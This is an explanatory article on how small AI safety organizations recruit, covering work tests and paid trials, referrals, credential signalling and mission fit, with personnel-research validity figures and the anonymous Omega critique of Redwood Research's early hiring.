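# How early-stage AI safety organizations hire: community networks, work trials and credential signals

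## How new AI safety organizations recruit

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system acts in ways its developers never intended. Many of the people who do this work are employed by large AI companies, universities and government institutes. Others work at small independent organizations, most of them only a few years old, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, study the inner workings of neural networks or draft policy. The founders of these young organizations look first for candidates among people they know or can ask about. They give candidates a sample of the real work, sometimes followed by a trial period on the team, and care a great deal whether a newcomer shares their view of the problem.

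### Small teams and the communities around them

A typical new AI safety organization was founded in 2021 or later, runs on grants, is led by a researcher and often has fewer than ten staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 400 in total in 2022. Of the 53 technical entries in its table that started in 2021 or later, 36 have fewer than ten staff. The table includes university groups, company safety teams and people working alone as well as nonprofits, and its staff numbers are estimates based on websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the true figure for that group was closer to 18 than 10. Errors of that size probably don't change the overall finding that many teams are small.

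The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Governments have also begun to fund it. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how Arcadia Impact, a London organization, won funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and then began hiring researchers for a new team, which now has eight members.

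A researcher who founds an organization tends to end up running the office at the expense of the research, with all coordination passing through them, according to *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one*. The writer, an operations specialist with twelve years of experience in other sectors, admits to being new to AI safety, so this is more a pattern from those sectors than a finding about the field.

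Many of the first recruits come from two overlapping communities. The effective altruism (EA) community is made up of the people, groups, events and funders connected with the project of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss reasoning and AI risk. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum, grew out of a team that its leader started in 2017 to revive the site and the community's intellectual life.

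The AI safety community has no formal membership. People meet through the same forums, introductory courses and conferences, and in a few cities they share a building. Redwood Research, an alignment research group, opened an office called Constellation where, in 2021, staff of the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy often worked side by side. London has a similar hub called LISA. The founder of Formation Research, who tells the story in *I started an AI safety research org*, finished an online course in 2024 and ticked a box expressing interest in starting an organization. The course leader, who had added the box, got in touch. The founder then received a small grant and spent eight weeks at LISA, and several people from the founder's network later became trustees or advisers. An outsider with the same idea would have had to find each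 of those contacts without an introduction.

### From first contact to job offer

Most hiring processes begin with a lead or an advertisement, followed roughly in order by an application form, a work test, interviews, reference checks, perhaps a work trial, and an offer. The steps vary between employers and may vary between roles at the same employer.

New AI safety organizations recruit some candidates through open advertisements and approach others directly. SaferAI, a small risk-management group, used to publish an advertisement and wait, but the internal memo *Building a high talent density organization* argues that the best people for a role probably never apply that way. It tells staff to go through their own contacts, ask training programmes for shortlists, and ask each strong person for the names of others. The memo also cites advice from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that founders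 should spend a third to a half of their time on hiring.

Most employers filling high-impact roles also share candidates with one another, according to *High-impact roles hire differently*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization in the EA community. The guide's writer applied to Open Philanthropy in 2018, was rejected, and was referred to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hired them.

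Applicants usually submit a CV and a few short answers through a form. This is where employers see credential signals, which are visible markers, such as a degree, a past employer or a fellowship, that they treat as evidence of ability. In its *Tech Lead* advertisement, Palisade Research asked for two passages of under 150 words each, one with evidence of self-directed work and one with evidence of "exceptional ability". For one role described in *Our Hiring Process*, staff at Epoch AI, an AI forecasting group, filter candidates on anonymized answers before looking at any CV, which keeps credentials out of the first round of selection.

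The work test comes next. It is a task of a few hours that the candidate does during the application and the employer grades. Arcadia Impact gave its applicants four hours to explain a gap in current AI safety research, say how they would approach it, and describe how they would get the results to the people who need them. Tests can also cover soft skills. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, by a hiring manager and grantmaker with over ten years' experience in the EA community, describes a two-hour test for career advisers. The candidate spends most of it on a call with a staff member, discussing people who might receive advice. According to 80,000 Hours, employers often set more work than the time allows to see what candidates put first and how openly they explain their shortcuts.

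Designing such a task takes effort. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that early versions of its tests could be flawed, and it began paying people to try them before applicants saw them. Personnel psychologists judge a test by its predictive validity, the correlation between scores at hiring and later performance in the job. This correlation would be one if scores predicted performance perfectly, and it is zero if they give no information about who will do well.

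Interviews come after the test, or sometimes before it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives unusually exact durations on its *We're hiring* page. A candidate has a 30-minute screening call, a take-home task of two to two and a half hours, typically three one-hour interviews about the role, and a final hour with the leadership. These add up to six and a half to seven hours.

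Employers then ask other people about the candidate. Founders most want a calibrated reference, which is a recommendation from someone whose standards the employer knows and can compare across candidates. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* explains that if the referee has worked with both the employer and the applicant, the employer knows roughly how good the referee's judgement is and how much the referee tends to praise everyone. In a small field, such referees are easy to find, but they also often like the candidate or have a stake in the outcome. The same piece favours giving their references less weight rather than ignoring them.

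The timing of reference checks varies. Open Philanthropy's *Expression of Interest* page placed them after the interviews and just before the offer. One commenter on *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, a post about recruitment at the Effective Altruism Foundation, preferred to check references earlier, when the employer is deciding whom to invite to a trial. An informative reference can then spare both sides the trial.

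### What people mean by a work trial

People in the field use "work trial" for three different demands on a candidate. Some use it for a take-home task of roughly two to eight hours, which fits into a weekend and is better called a work test. In a work trial proper, a candidate does real work with the team for days to months before a hiring decision. Someone with a full-time job can usually take leave for a trial of one to three days, but generally has to resign for one that lasts several weeks or months.

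METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, typically asks candidates to do a work trial of about two days in person, and pays for their time, travel and lodging, according to its *Careers* page. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference campus and is not a research group, has a longer trial of one or two weeks, followed by an extended trial of one to three months if the first goes well.

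| Employer | Work test | Work trial |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 2 to 2.5 hours | none listed |
| METR | one or more, at home, paid | about 2 days, in person, paid |
| Epoch AI, one role | usually a couple of hours, paid | 2 weeks, paid |
| Epoch AI, another role | 5 to 10 hours, paid | none listed |
| Palisade Research, tech lead | none listed | 1 to 2 weeks, paid |
| Lightcone | none listed | 1 to 2 weeks, then 1 to 3 months |
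| Open Philanthropy | 1 to 3 tests, paid | none listed |

Organizations vary widely in how much time they ask of candidates. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, more than ten times what Apollo Research asks of a candidate from first call to last interview.

A months-long trial resembles ordinary probation, except that the work ends on an agreed date unless the employer makes an offer, whereas an employee on probation keeps the job unless the employer ends it. In the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff at will, the practical difference may be small. But a candidate may give up a secure job for income guaranteed only until the trial ends. For this reason, Lightcone treats its arrangement as negotiable and accepts that some people will need a firmer offer first. Applicants and employers still disagree about whether long trials are fair.

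### Why one bad hire weighs so much

Founders put this much effort into hiring because they fear a mis-hire, meaning a hire that the employer, the employee or both come to regard as a mistake. One person is 12.5% of a team of eight but only 0.25% of a company of 400, where colleagues can work around the problem. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* says that a large company can cope with a mediocre employee, but that a single mediocre early hire could decide whether a start-up succeeds or fails.

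A struggling recruit can set a team that size back by more than the percentage suggests, because the founder usually does the supervising. The founder is often also the lead researcher, the fundraiser and the person who runs payroll. If the recruit takes up one day of the founder's week, the organization loses a fifth of the time of the person everyone else depends on, as well as the recruit's output. An unfilled post also reduces the team's capacity by an eighth, but it requires no supervision. This difference partly explains why a founder might leave a post open for months.

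### Four practices and the reasons founders give

Because they fear hiring the wrong person, new AI safety organizations commonly recruit through the community, run paid trials, and weigh agreement with the mission above demonstrated skill. They also often take on staff before they have anyone experienced in managing them, although the same fear is a reason to wait.

Recruiting through the community is fast, brings in people the founder can check, and requires less explanation. *Hiring non-EA talent* argues for looking outside more often, citing two part-time outsiders who did well at EA Serbia, but concedes that insiders have advantages. A capable professional can quickly learn the community's working habits, such as making rough numerical estimates of uncertain quantities, but someone has to explain each one, and a dozen such explanations slow a small team down. The first several hires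 also set the culture that later ones join. Redwood Research hired almost exclusively from the EA community in its early years, and outside critics later faulted it for this.

Founders use paid trials in the hope of seeing candidates do the job itself instead of a proxy for it. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* notes that an employer otherwise has only a CV and three to ten hours of interviews to go on. Over a few days in the office, founders can see how someone takes criticism, asks for help or decides what to do when the instructions run out. Pay makes it easier for people without savings to take part, although two weeks' pay does not replace a salary that a candidate has given up.

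The third practice is hiring for agenda fit, meaning a candidate's agreement with and enthusiasm for an organization's mission and research agenda. Founders value it partly because they cannot match industry pay. Lightcone, for example, aims to pay about 70% of what a person would earn in industry. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports from conversations with hiring managers that organizations of under 50 people, unable to pay as much as big technology companies, look for motivation beyond money. BlueDot runs training courses and recommends its own in that piece as a signal of such motivation. Agenda fit also matters because staff do varied work. 80,000 Hours mentions lawyers who ran conferences and accountants who met applicants at job fairs. People do such work better when they understand what the organization is for, and early staff at a small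 group soon have to make decisions on their own.

Employers measure agenda fit through values screening, asking about a candidate's motivation and shared values in applications or interviews. Apollo Research asks about mission alignment in the first call and again in the last interview. Hiring-side interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* say that questions at other organizations can be about which events someone has attended, which programmes they have joined and whether they know the vocabulary. Those questions don't measure agenda fit, since a person may care about AI risk without ever having met an effective altruist. A person may also share the mission while doubting the research plan. 80,000 Hours tells applicants that they need to value the ultimate mission but may disagree about tactics.

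The last practice is limited by supervision capacity, the number of junior staff an organization's experienced people can direct without the work getting worse. Founders who hire beyond that limit mostly justify it by urgency. A founder of Apollo Research, writing in *There should be more AI safety orgs* soon after the group began, guessed that there were two to twenty times as many hireable people as places for them. He based this only on his impressions of hiring rounds and training programmes. He argued that most experienced mentors held well-paid posts at the big laboratories, so waiting for them would leave hireable people idle. He also argued that people can learn research leadership and management on the job, though they will make mistakes. He thought little would be lost if an organization folded, because its staff would take what they had learned to the next one.

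A leader of MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, makes a similar case in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He wants the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years, which requires annual growth of 33% to 78%. By his figures, the number of working researchers grows by about 25% a year. He acknowledges that he is a founder and has an interest in the conclusion. The founder of Apollo Research acknowledged the same interest, and added that it is normally much smarter to join an existing organization and find a mentor there. Conjecture, a London company that started in 2022, was among the organizations that grew quickly under inexperienced managers, and both its critics and its founders have since written about the results.

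## What personnel and start-up research shows about hiring

Founders who set work tests, call referees or hire people they already know are trying to predict how well someone will do the job. Psychologists have measured the accuracy of such predictions since the first decade of the 20th century, and economists have more recently run experiments on referrals. They mostly studied ordinary jobs, often at large employers, and none of the studies below covered an AI safety organization.

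### How well each method predicts performance

For many years, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) was the standard summary. It drew on 85 years of research to estimate the predictive validity of 19 selection methods. Its figures came from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. A single study usually covered only 40 to 70 employees, so chance alone could make the same test look useful in one company and useless in another.

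Work sample tests scored highest, at 0.54. In a work sample test, a candidate carries out part of the job, which makes it the method most similar to the work tests that AI safety organizations set. Structured interviews and cognitive ability tests both scored 0.51. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by a fixed procedure.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) re-examines the evidence and gives lower validity estimates for most of these methods. It also estimates how much validity varies between workplaces. The last column of the table gives the value that a method's validity should exceed in about nine out of ten workplaces.

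| Method | 1998 estimate | Re-estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Peer ratings | 0.49 | none | none |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | none | none |
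| Reference checks | 0.26 | none | none |
| Years of education | 0.10 | none | none |

Sackett and colleagues had too little information to make new estimates for the methods in the last four rows. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lowered the estimate for cognitive tests further, to 0.23.

Even the better hiring methods leave most of the variation in job performance unexplained. A test with a validity of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of it (0.33 squared).

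### Why the estimates fell

Much of the change comes from one statistical correction, which adjusts for range restriction. Suppose an employer tests everyone who applies, hires the top tenth and later compares their test scores with their performance. The comparison includes only high scorers, whose scores differ little, so the test looks less predictive than it was among all applicants. If its validity among applicants was 0.33, the correlation among staff would be only about 0.14.

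To correct for it, they need to know how much more widely scores vary among applicants than among staff. Let U be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores, and let r be the correlation among employees. When the employer has selected on the test itself, the estimated validity for applicants is

U × r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

The 1998 estimate for structured interviews started from an observed correlation of 0.28. Correcting for errors in supervisors' ratings, which served as the measure of performance, raised it to 0.37. Correcting for range restriction, with a U of 1.47, then raised it to 0.51.

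Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but say that researchers applied it to the wrong studies. Psychologists sometimes test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired, but in about 80% of studies they test people who already work for the employer. The employer chose those people by other means, so any narrowing of their scores is indirect and usually slight. Hiring the better half of applicants on the test itself reduces the standard deviation of scores to 0.60 of its original value, while hiring the better half on a different measure that correlates with the test at 0.5 reduces it only to 0.92. Sackett and colleagues found no two common methods with a correlation much above 0.5. Yet researchers had typically calculated U from a few studies of applicants and applied it to all the others.

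The estimate for cognitive tests depended heavily on this step. It came from several hundred studies of a U.S. Employment Service aptitude test, in which employers had not used the scores to hire anyone. Hunter still estimated U at 1.5, by pooling employees from many jobs and treating them as the applicants for each one. A later set of 264 similar studies gave a U of 1.06. Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction, added European studies, and got a new estimate of 0.31 for cognitive tests.

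The estimate for work samples fell for a different reason. Schmidt and Hunter had not corrected the 0.54 for range restriction, because their data did not allow it. Sackett and colleagues replaced that source with a newer meta-analysis of 54 studies, in which the average observed correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for errors in the measures of performance.

Psychologists still disagree about the new figures. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the advice to leave studies of existing staff uncorrected. Other critics object that Sackett and colleagues pooled simple and complex jobs. This matters for research posts because Schmidt and Hunter reported a validity for cognitive tests of 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 in completely unskilled ones. Both numbers include the disputed correction,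 but the gap between them suggests that an average over all jobs may understate the tests' validity for researchers.

The dispute over range restriction probably matters less to a founder than to psychologists. When Sackett and colleagues recalculated their figures with the heaviest indirect restriction they considered plausible, the order of the methods stayed the same. Structured interviews rose from 0.42 to 0.45, work samples from 0.33 to 0.36, and cognitive tests from 0.31 to 0.34.

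The low-end figures are arguably more useful to a small employer than the averages. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but it varies so much between workplaces that their low-end figure is below that of work samples. A founder who has never designed a structured interview can't assume an average result, so a work test may be safer. An unstructured interview, such as an informal conversation over coffee, may not predict job performance.

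Employers rarely rely on one method, and combinations do better than single methods. Sackett and colleagues took five common methods and calculated the validity of every combination of one to five of them. The mean was 0.47, close to the 0.51 from the older figures.

### Many applicants or a few known people

A founder can advertise openly and choose from many strangers, or choose from a few candidates whom people in their network already know a lot about. The choice depends on how many candidates each route brings in and how accurately the founder can judge them.

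Schmidt and Hunter calculate the yearly gain per hire from a better selection method by multiplying the improvement in validity, the standard deviation of job performance, and the average standardized score of the people hired. For a single vacancy, that average is the best candidate's score.

This leads to a simple model of the founder's choice. Put both the signal (a test score, say, or a referee's opinion) and later performance on a scale with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r, which means that both follow bell curves and that expected performance rises in a straight line with the signal. A candidate with a signal of s then has an expected performance of r × s. If the founder hires the top scorer among n candidates,

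expected performance = r × E[max of n],

where E[max of n] is the average highest value in n random draws from the bell curve. It is 1.16 for five draws and 2.25 for fifty. The result is in standard deviations above the mean of the pool.

The cases below are illustrative, and no organization supplied the numbers.

| Illustrative case | n | r | Expected performance | Chance of a below-average hire |
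|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open applicants, one work test | 50 | 0.33 | 0.74 | about 22% |
| People the founder knows well | 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | about 22% |
| Open applicants, better assessment | 50 | 0.50 | 1.12 | about 11% |

With a single work test, hiring from fifty strangers gives almost the same result as hiring from five acquaintances. Assessing the strangers more accurately gives the larger pool an advantage. An employer could get close to the third case by adding a structured interview to the work test. If scores on the two correlate at 0.3, the best weighting of them has a validity of about 0.47.

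Attracting more applicants helps much less than assessing them more accurately. Going from 50 candidates to 100 raises the average highest score from 2.25 to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If scores correlate with job performance at r = 0.33, this adds less than 0.1 standard deviations to the top scorer's expected performance. Raising r to 0.5 with 50 candidates adds almost 0.4.

In professional and managerial jobs, according to Schmidt and Hunter, one standard deviation of performance equals 48% of an average worker's output. On that basis, the hire in the first case would produce about 36% more than an average applicant, and the hire in the third about 54% more.

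The comparison so far assumes that both pools have the same mean, which is unlikely in practice. If the people a founder knows are on average d standard deviations better than open applicants, their expected result becomes d + 0.70. With a d of 0.05, they beat fifty applicants assessed with one work test, and with a d of about 0.43, they match fifty applicants given the better assessment. But d can also be negative. A founder's research friends may include few people who have run payroll or managed a team, so for an operations post d might be −0.3, and their expected result would fall to 0.40.

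People in a network may also be more alike than strangers. If their performance varies only two-thirds as much, the founder's gain from choosing among them falls from 0.70 to about 0.47.

The r of 0.6 is the assumption most favourable to the network, and it exceeds the 1998 figure for every individual method in the first table. Hiring managers in AI safety often trust references above other evidence, yet Schmidt and Hunter put reference checks at 0.26. With five candidates, that gives an expected performance of 0.30, while peer ratings, at 0.49, would give 0.57. A founder who has worked with someone for two years probably knows more than a referee conveys in a phone call, so 0.6 isn't absurd, but none of these studies establishes it.

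The job tryout is the closest thing in this research to a work trial. The employer hires people after little screening, watches them work and dismisses those who fall short. In the older data, tryouts have a validity of 0.44, compared with 0.54 for work sample tests. The newer figure for work sample tests is 0.33, but it can't be compared directly with the older figure for tryouts. Schmidt and Hunter also describe tryouts as much more expensive than cognitive tests.

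The formula also ignores the time spent on testing and the possibility that applicants decline offers. If fifty people took a four-hour test like Arcadia Impact's, they would spend 200 hours on it in total, and someone would have to grade the results. If the best applicant declines, the second-best of fifty has an average score of 1.85, which reduces expected performance in the first case from 0.74 to 0.61. A candidate who already knows the team may be more likely to accept.

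### What referrals reveal

It is hard to tell from company records whether referrals carry useful information. An employer who trusts a referral may hire an applicant with a weaker CV, who may then perform no better than other employees even though the referral was accurate.

Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, avoided this problem by acting as the employer and hiring applicants whether or not they looked promising. In 2013 they ran three experiments on oDesk, a website where companies hire freelancers for remote work. They first hired experienced workers in the Philippines who had good ratings from earlier clients, and asked each to recommend up to three others, without paying for recommendations. They then invited the recommended people and a random sample of other workers to apply, and hired everyone who applied at three dollars an hour or less. In total, 1,266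 workers took part, including those who made the recommendations, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*.

In the first experiment, referred and non-referred workers tested an airline's website every other day for 12 days. The referred workers performed better and were less likely to drop out. Four months later, Pallais and Sands offered the same people work at what appeared to be a new company, where their referrers did not work. Referred workers again did substantially better and stayed longer, and little or none of the difference was visible in their CVs. This is good evidence that the referrers knew something about these workers that an employer could not have learned from an application.

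Pallais and Sands also tested whether people work harder to protect a friend's reputation. They gave some referrers daily updates on their referrals' performance and implied that a promotion depended on it. Other referred workers knew that their referrer would never find out how they did. The monitored workers did not perform significantly better. In the remaining experiment, pairs of workers had to agree on a slogan, and each partner had half of the instructions. Referred workers did substantially better with their own referrer than with someone else's.

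These results give some support to founders who hire through their networks, since small research teams also need people who work well together. But the tasks were simple, and Pallais and Sands caution that jobs on the site are much shorter than ordinary employment. Someone who can tell which friend will reliably test a website may not know which friend will choose good research problems. Also, 68% of the referred workers applied, compared with 6% of the others, so the few strangers who answered an unexpected invitation may not have been typical.

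Burks and colleagues studied referrals at nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred employees performed about as well as others on most measures but were less likely to leave. They also brought in higher profits per worker, but that difference came entirely from people referred by highly productive employees. A founder would therefore do better to ask the strongest colleagues for names than to ask everyone.

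Paying for referrals seems to be a poor way to get better candidates. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programmes at randomly chosen stores of a grocery chain. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals but lowered their quality. Stores with a programme still lost 15% fewer staff, mainly because employees who had not been referred also stayed longer. Apparently, they stayed because staff valued having a part in hiring. If so, an organization could get much of the benefit by involving its staff in open recruitment.

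*The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries* (Hoffman, 2017) lists lower turnover, lower recruiting costs and possibly higher productivity among the benefits of referrals. Only higher productivity is about finding better people. For a new organization, where the founder does most of the recruiting, the time saved may be enough to justify using referrals.

Referrals also tend to reproduce the existing staff. Burks and colleagues found that workers refer people who resemble them in behaviour as well as background, so unsafe workers refer other unsafe workers. An organization that hires its first five employees from the EA community and then asks them for names will probably hire a sixth from the same place. The new employee is likely to share the others' strengths and their gaps, such as never having managed anyone.

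Other selection methods also affect a team's make-up. In Sackett and colleagues' data, white candidates scored on average 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black candidates on work samples and 0.23 higher in structured interviews. An organization that replaces referrals with a single work test may therefore attract a wider pool of applicants but still end up with a shortlist that lacks diversity.

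### Why credentials can carry information

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed why an employer might sensibly pay people with degrees more even if they had learned nothing useful. His model requires only that capable people can earn a degree with less effort than others.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else, meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers would have to spend y to meet it, so they don't if y is above 1. More productive workers would spend only y/2, so they do if y is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

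A competitive research fellowship can work in the same way. Someone with a talent for research finds it easier to win a place and finish a project, so a completed fellowship is some evidence of that talent even if it taught them nothing. A founder with one afternoon to review 200 applications has good reason to use this evidence.

The model also shows how credentials can become wasteful. A requirement of 1.9 sorts people no better than a requirement of 1.1, yet it costs the more productive workers 0.95 instead of 0.55. If every employer starts to expect two fellowships instead of one, applicants spend longer qualifying, and employers may learn nothing more about them.

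A credential stops being a good signal when how hard it is to earn depends on something other than ability. An unpaid programme in an expensive city is manageable for someone with savings but nearly impossible for someone with children to support, so an employer who relies on it partly selects for money and free time. A credential is also less useful once the employer can see applicants' work, as Arcadia Impact could when it graded its applicants' tests.

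Applicants for a given post have often had similar amounts of schooling, so the low figure for years of education, 0.10, doesn't show that degrees carry no information. It does suggest that a founder choosing from a shortlist of graduates should not expect much from favouring the one with the most years at university.

### Why agenda fit can matter, and when it misleads

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak made the economic case for hiring people who share an organization's mission. They were writing about schools, charities and public services, where staff may care about the result for its own sake.

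In the basic version of their model, a worker chooses an effort e, which is also the probability that a project succeeds, and which costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and earns the worker a bonus b. A worker who shares the mission also gets personal satisfaction θ from success. The worker's best choice is e = b + θ, so motivation can substitute for a bonus. If the worker has no better offer elsewhere and θ is smaller than π, the employer does best by setting the bonus at (π − θ)/2, which makes effort (π + θ)/2.

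If π is 0.8, a worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time, while a worker with a θ of 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time. The employer gets more effort for a smaller bonus, and founders hope for something similar when they hire committed people at below-industry salaries.

But mission motivation (θ) increases effort, not ability. A devoted researcher with poor judgement will work hard on the wrong experiment. Besley and Ghatak also warn that close agreement about the mission can make an organization conservative and resistant to innovation. This may be a serious problem for a young research group, because its first research agenda could easily be wrong and a team chosen for enthusiasm about that agenda would have trouble noticing.

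The argument for agenda fit also depends on employers being able to identify people who really share the mission. Under Spence's condition, an interview can do this only if insincere candidates find it harder to give the right answers. If sincere and insincere candidates can say equally easily that AI risk keeps them awake at night, both will say it, and the employer will learn nothing from the answer. Knowing the community's vocabulary is hardly better evidence, since insincere insiders learn it as easily as sincere ones.

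A sacrifice is harder to fake. Lightcone offers about 70% of an industry salary, so a candidate who accepts when they could earn the full amount has given some evidence of caring about the work. Acceptance is much weaker evidence when the candidate has no industry offer. Several months of unpaid work on AI safety might also be convincing, though some candidates can't afford to do it.

There is little direct evidence on agenda fit. The closest measure in the personnel research is the match between a person's vocational interests and the type of work, for which Sackett and colleagues give a validity of 0.24. That is higher than their figure for unstructured interviews, but it varies widely between settings, with a low end of −0.08. It also concerns interest in a type of work rather than agreement with an employer's theory of what will go wrong with AI. It therefore seems reasonable to ask whether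 a candidate enjoys research, but the finding seems to give little support for rejecting someone who doubts the research plan.

### Growing fast and hiring managers

Founders must also decide how quickly to grow and when to hire managers. In *When Do Startups Scale?*, Saerom Lee and J. Daniel Kim studied the timing of growth using job advertisements from American start-ups. They treated a company's first advertisements for managers and sales staff as the start of scaling. Companies that began scaling within 12 months of their founding were 20 to 40% more likely to fail than those that waited.

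The authors suggest that early scalers commit themselves before they know whether their product is any good. Consistent with this, the link between early scaling and failure was weaker among companies that ran A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions of a product. A research group that hires ten people for an untested agenda takes a similar risk, because the new staff need projects, and projects built on the agenda make it harder to abandon.

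The finding is evidence against rapid growth, but it may also be evidence against hiring managers early to deal with growing pains. Lee and Kim counted advertisements for managers as part of scaling, so a founder who hires a manager in the first year is doing something associated with failure. But the study is observational, and companies that scale early may differ from others in ways that the data don't capture. Hiring a manager to help six existing researchers is also different from hiring one to build a sales department.

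In a separate paper, *The Myth of the Flat Start-up*, Lee examined the number of management layers at new video game companies. Companies with more layers tended to do better commercially but worse creatively. Lee's explanation is that when there are too few managers, they become overloaded, and staff get into power struggles or explore unproductive ideas.

Research groups need both new ideas and finished work, so the result doesn't settle whether they need managers, though it fits the idea of supervision capacity. Three experienced researchers can probably explore freely without a manager, but six junior colleagues would need direction. Hiring fewer juniors would reduce that need without adding a layer of management.

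### From ordinary jobs to research

These results carry over to research only in part, mainly because research performance is hard to judge. Most of the validity studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and even in ordinary work, supervisors agree only moderately about the same employee. Sackett and colleagues cite an average correlation between two raters of 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones. Agreement about AI safety research may well be lower, since the value of a result can depend on how AI systems develop over the next several years.

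Statistical corrections for random disagreement between raters can't remove a mistake that all the raters share. Suppose a founder strongly prefers mathematical arguments, grades work tests by that preference, and judges the new researcher's output the same way a year later. Test scores and performance ratings will correlate well, whether or not the problem needs mathematical arguments.

Small organizations can't easily check whether their own hiring methods work. If a test's observed correlation with performance is 0.33 across eight employees, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.84, so the test could predict performance very well or favor weaker candidates. With 50 employees the interval would still run from 0.06 to 0.56, and most AI safety organizations will never hire 50 people for similar jobs.

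The general advantage of methods that resemble the job seems more likely to hold. Sackett and colleagues found that measures designed for a particular job, such as work samples and structured interviews, tended to beat general measures of ability or personality. There is no obvious reason why research should be an exception, as long as the work sample includes the hard part of the job. A four-hour exercise can show whether someone reasons clearly about an experiment, but not whether they would give up on a failing project after four months.

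Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and knowledge tests don't generally suit entry-level jobs where people learn the necessary skills after they start. Many new AI safety researchers learn this way. A test of existing research skill may favour a candidate who has already spent a year on fellowships over a quicker learner who has not, and the founder may never find out how the rejected candidate would have done.

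## The outside critique of Redwood Research and the replies

Redwood Research, the alignment group that opened the Constellation office in Berkeley, is one of the few AI safety organizations whose early hiring outsiders have examined in public. At the end of March 2023, anonymous authors calling themselves Omega published a long critique of it on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that Redwood recruited almost exclusively from the EA community and therefore lacked experienced machine-learning researchers. They said this inexperience led to avoidable research failures, then abrupt changes of direction, then layoffs. The post drew about 90 comments, some from Redwood's chief executive, one of its advisers and people who had worked there.

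### Who Omega were and how they worked

By their own description, Omega's two main authors were a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person who knew the EA community. They planned to evaluate organizations that received over $10 million a year and had faced little outside scrutiny, and they later published a similar post about Conjecture.

Omega drew on published research, their own observations, and conversations with current and former Redwood staff and people who had spent time around Constellation. When an author was the source of a claim, they often couldn't say so without revealing their identity, so readers can't always tell whether a claim comes from several employees or from one author's memory. Omega said they stayed anonymous for professional reasons and warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to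 gain.

Omega spent at least 50 hours on the post and sent a draft to Redwood, which replied with corrections. They didn't show the final version to independent reviewers, and later said that such reviewers would have caught some of its problems. Over the next five days they removed an incident that hadn't happened at Constellation, and reworded a complaint about the office's atmosphere after a reader called it too vague to mean anything. They also corrected a claim that no other nonprofit lab had received as much from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it received $30 million in 2017, which whoever wrote the claim hadn't known. None of the edits they logged changed the numbers on staff or trials.

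Some readers objected to publishing such critiques at all. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accepts that anonymity can help whistleblowers, but argues that people accused of bad character or ineffective research should be able to face their accuser, and that anonymous accusations are easy to abuse. In *Omega's Shortform*, a reader replied to Omega that they disagreed "quite strongly" with both critiques, but offered to help with future ones and wanted more people to scrutinize organizations in the field.

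### The staffing figures

In *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) named Nate Thomas as chief executive, himself as chief technology officer and Bill Zito as chief operating officer. The board members were Thomas, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center and had proposed one of Redwood's first projects. Karnofsky was a co-head of Open Philanthropy, which supplied about $20 million of the $21 million that Omega could trace to Redwood. Roughly a third of that money paid for Constellation, and the remaining $14 million or so was for Redwood's own work.

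Redwood received its first $10 million in 2021, when it had little to show beyond its founders' reputation. Well-known people in the field had vouched for them. Christiano, for example, wrote that the team's priorities were unusually close to his own. In a sense, Redwood was funded for agenda fit, a criterion it later applied to its own hires.

According to Omega, Redwood had 15 researchers at its peak, or 20 with interns, and 10 when Omega wrote. These counts include people on work trials. About ten people had left, through several rounds of layoffs and other departures.

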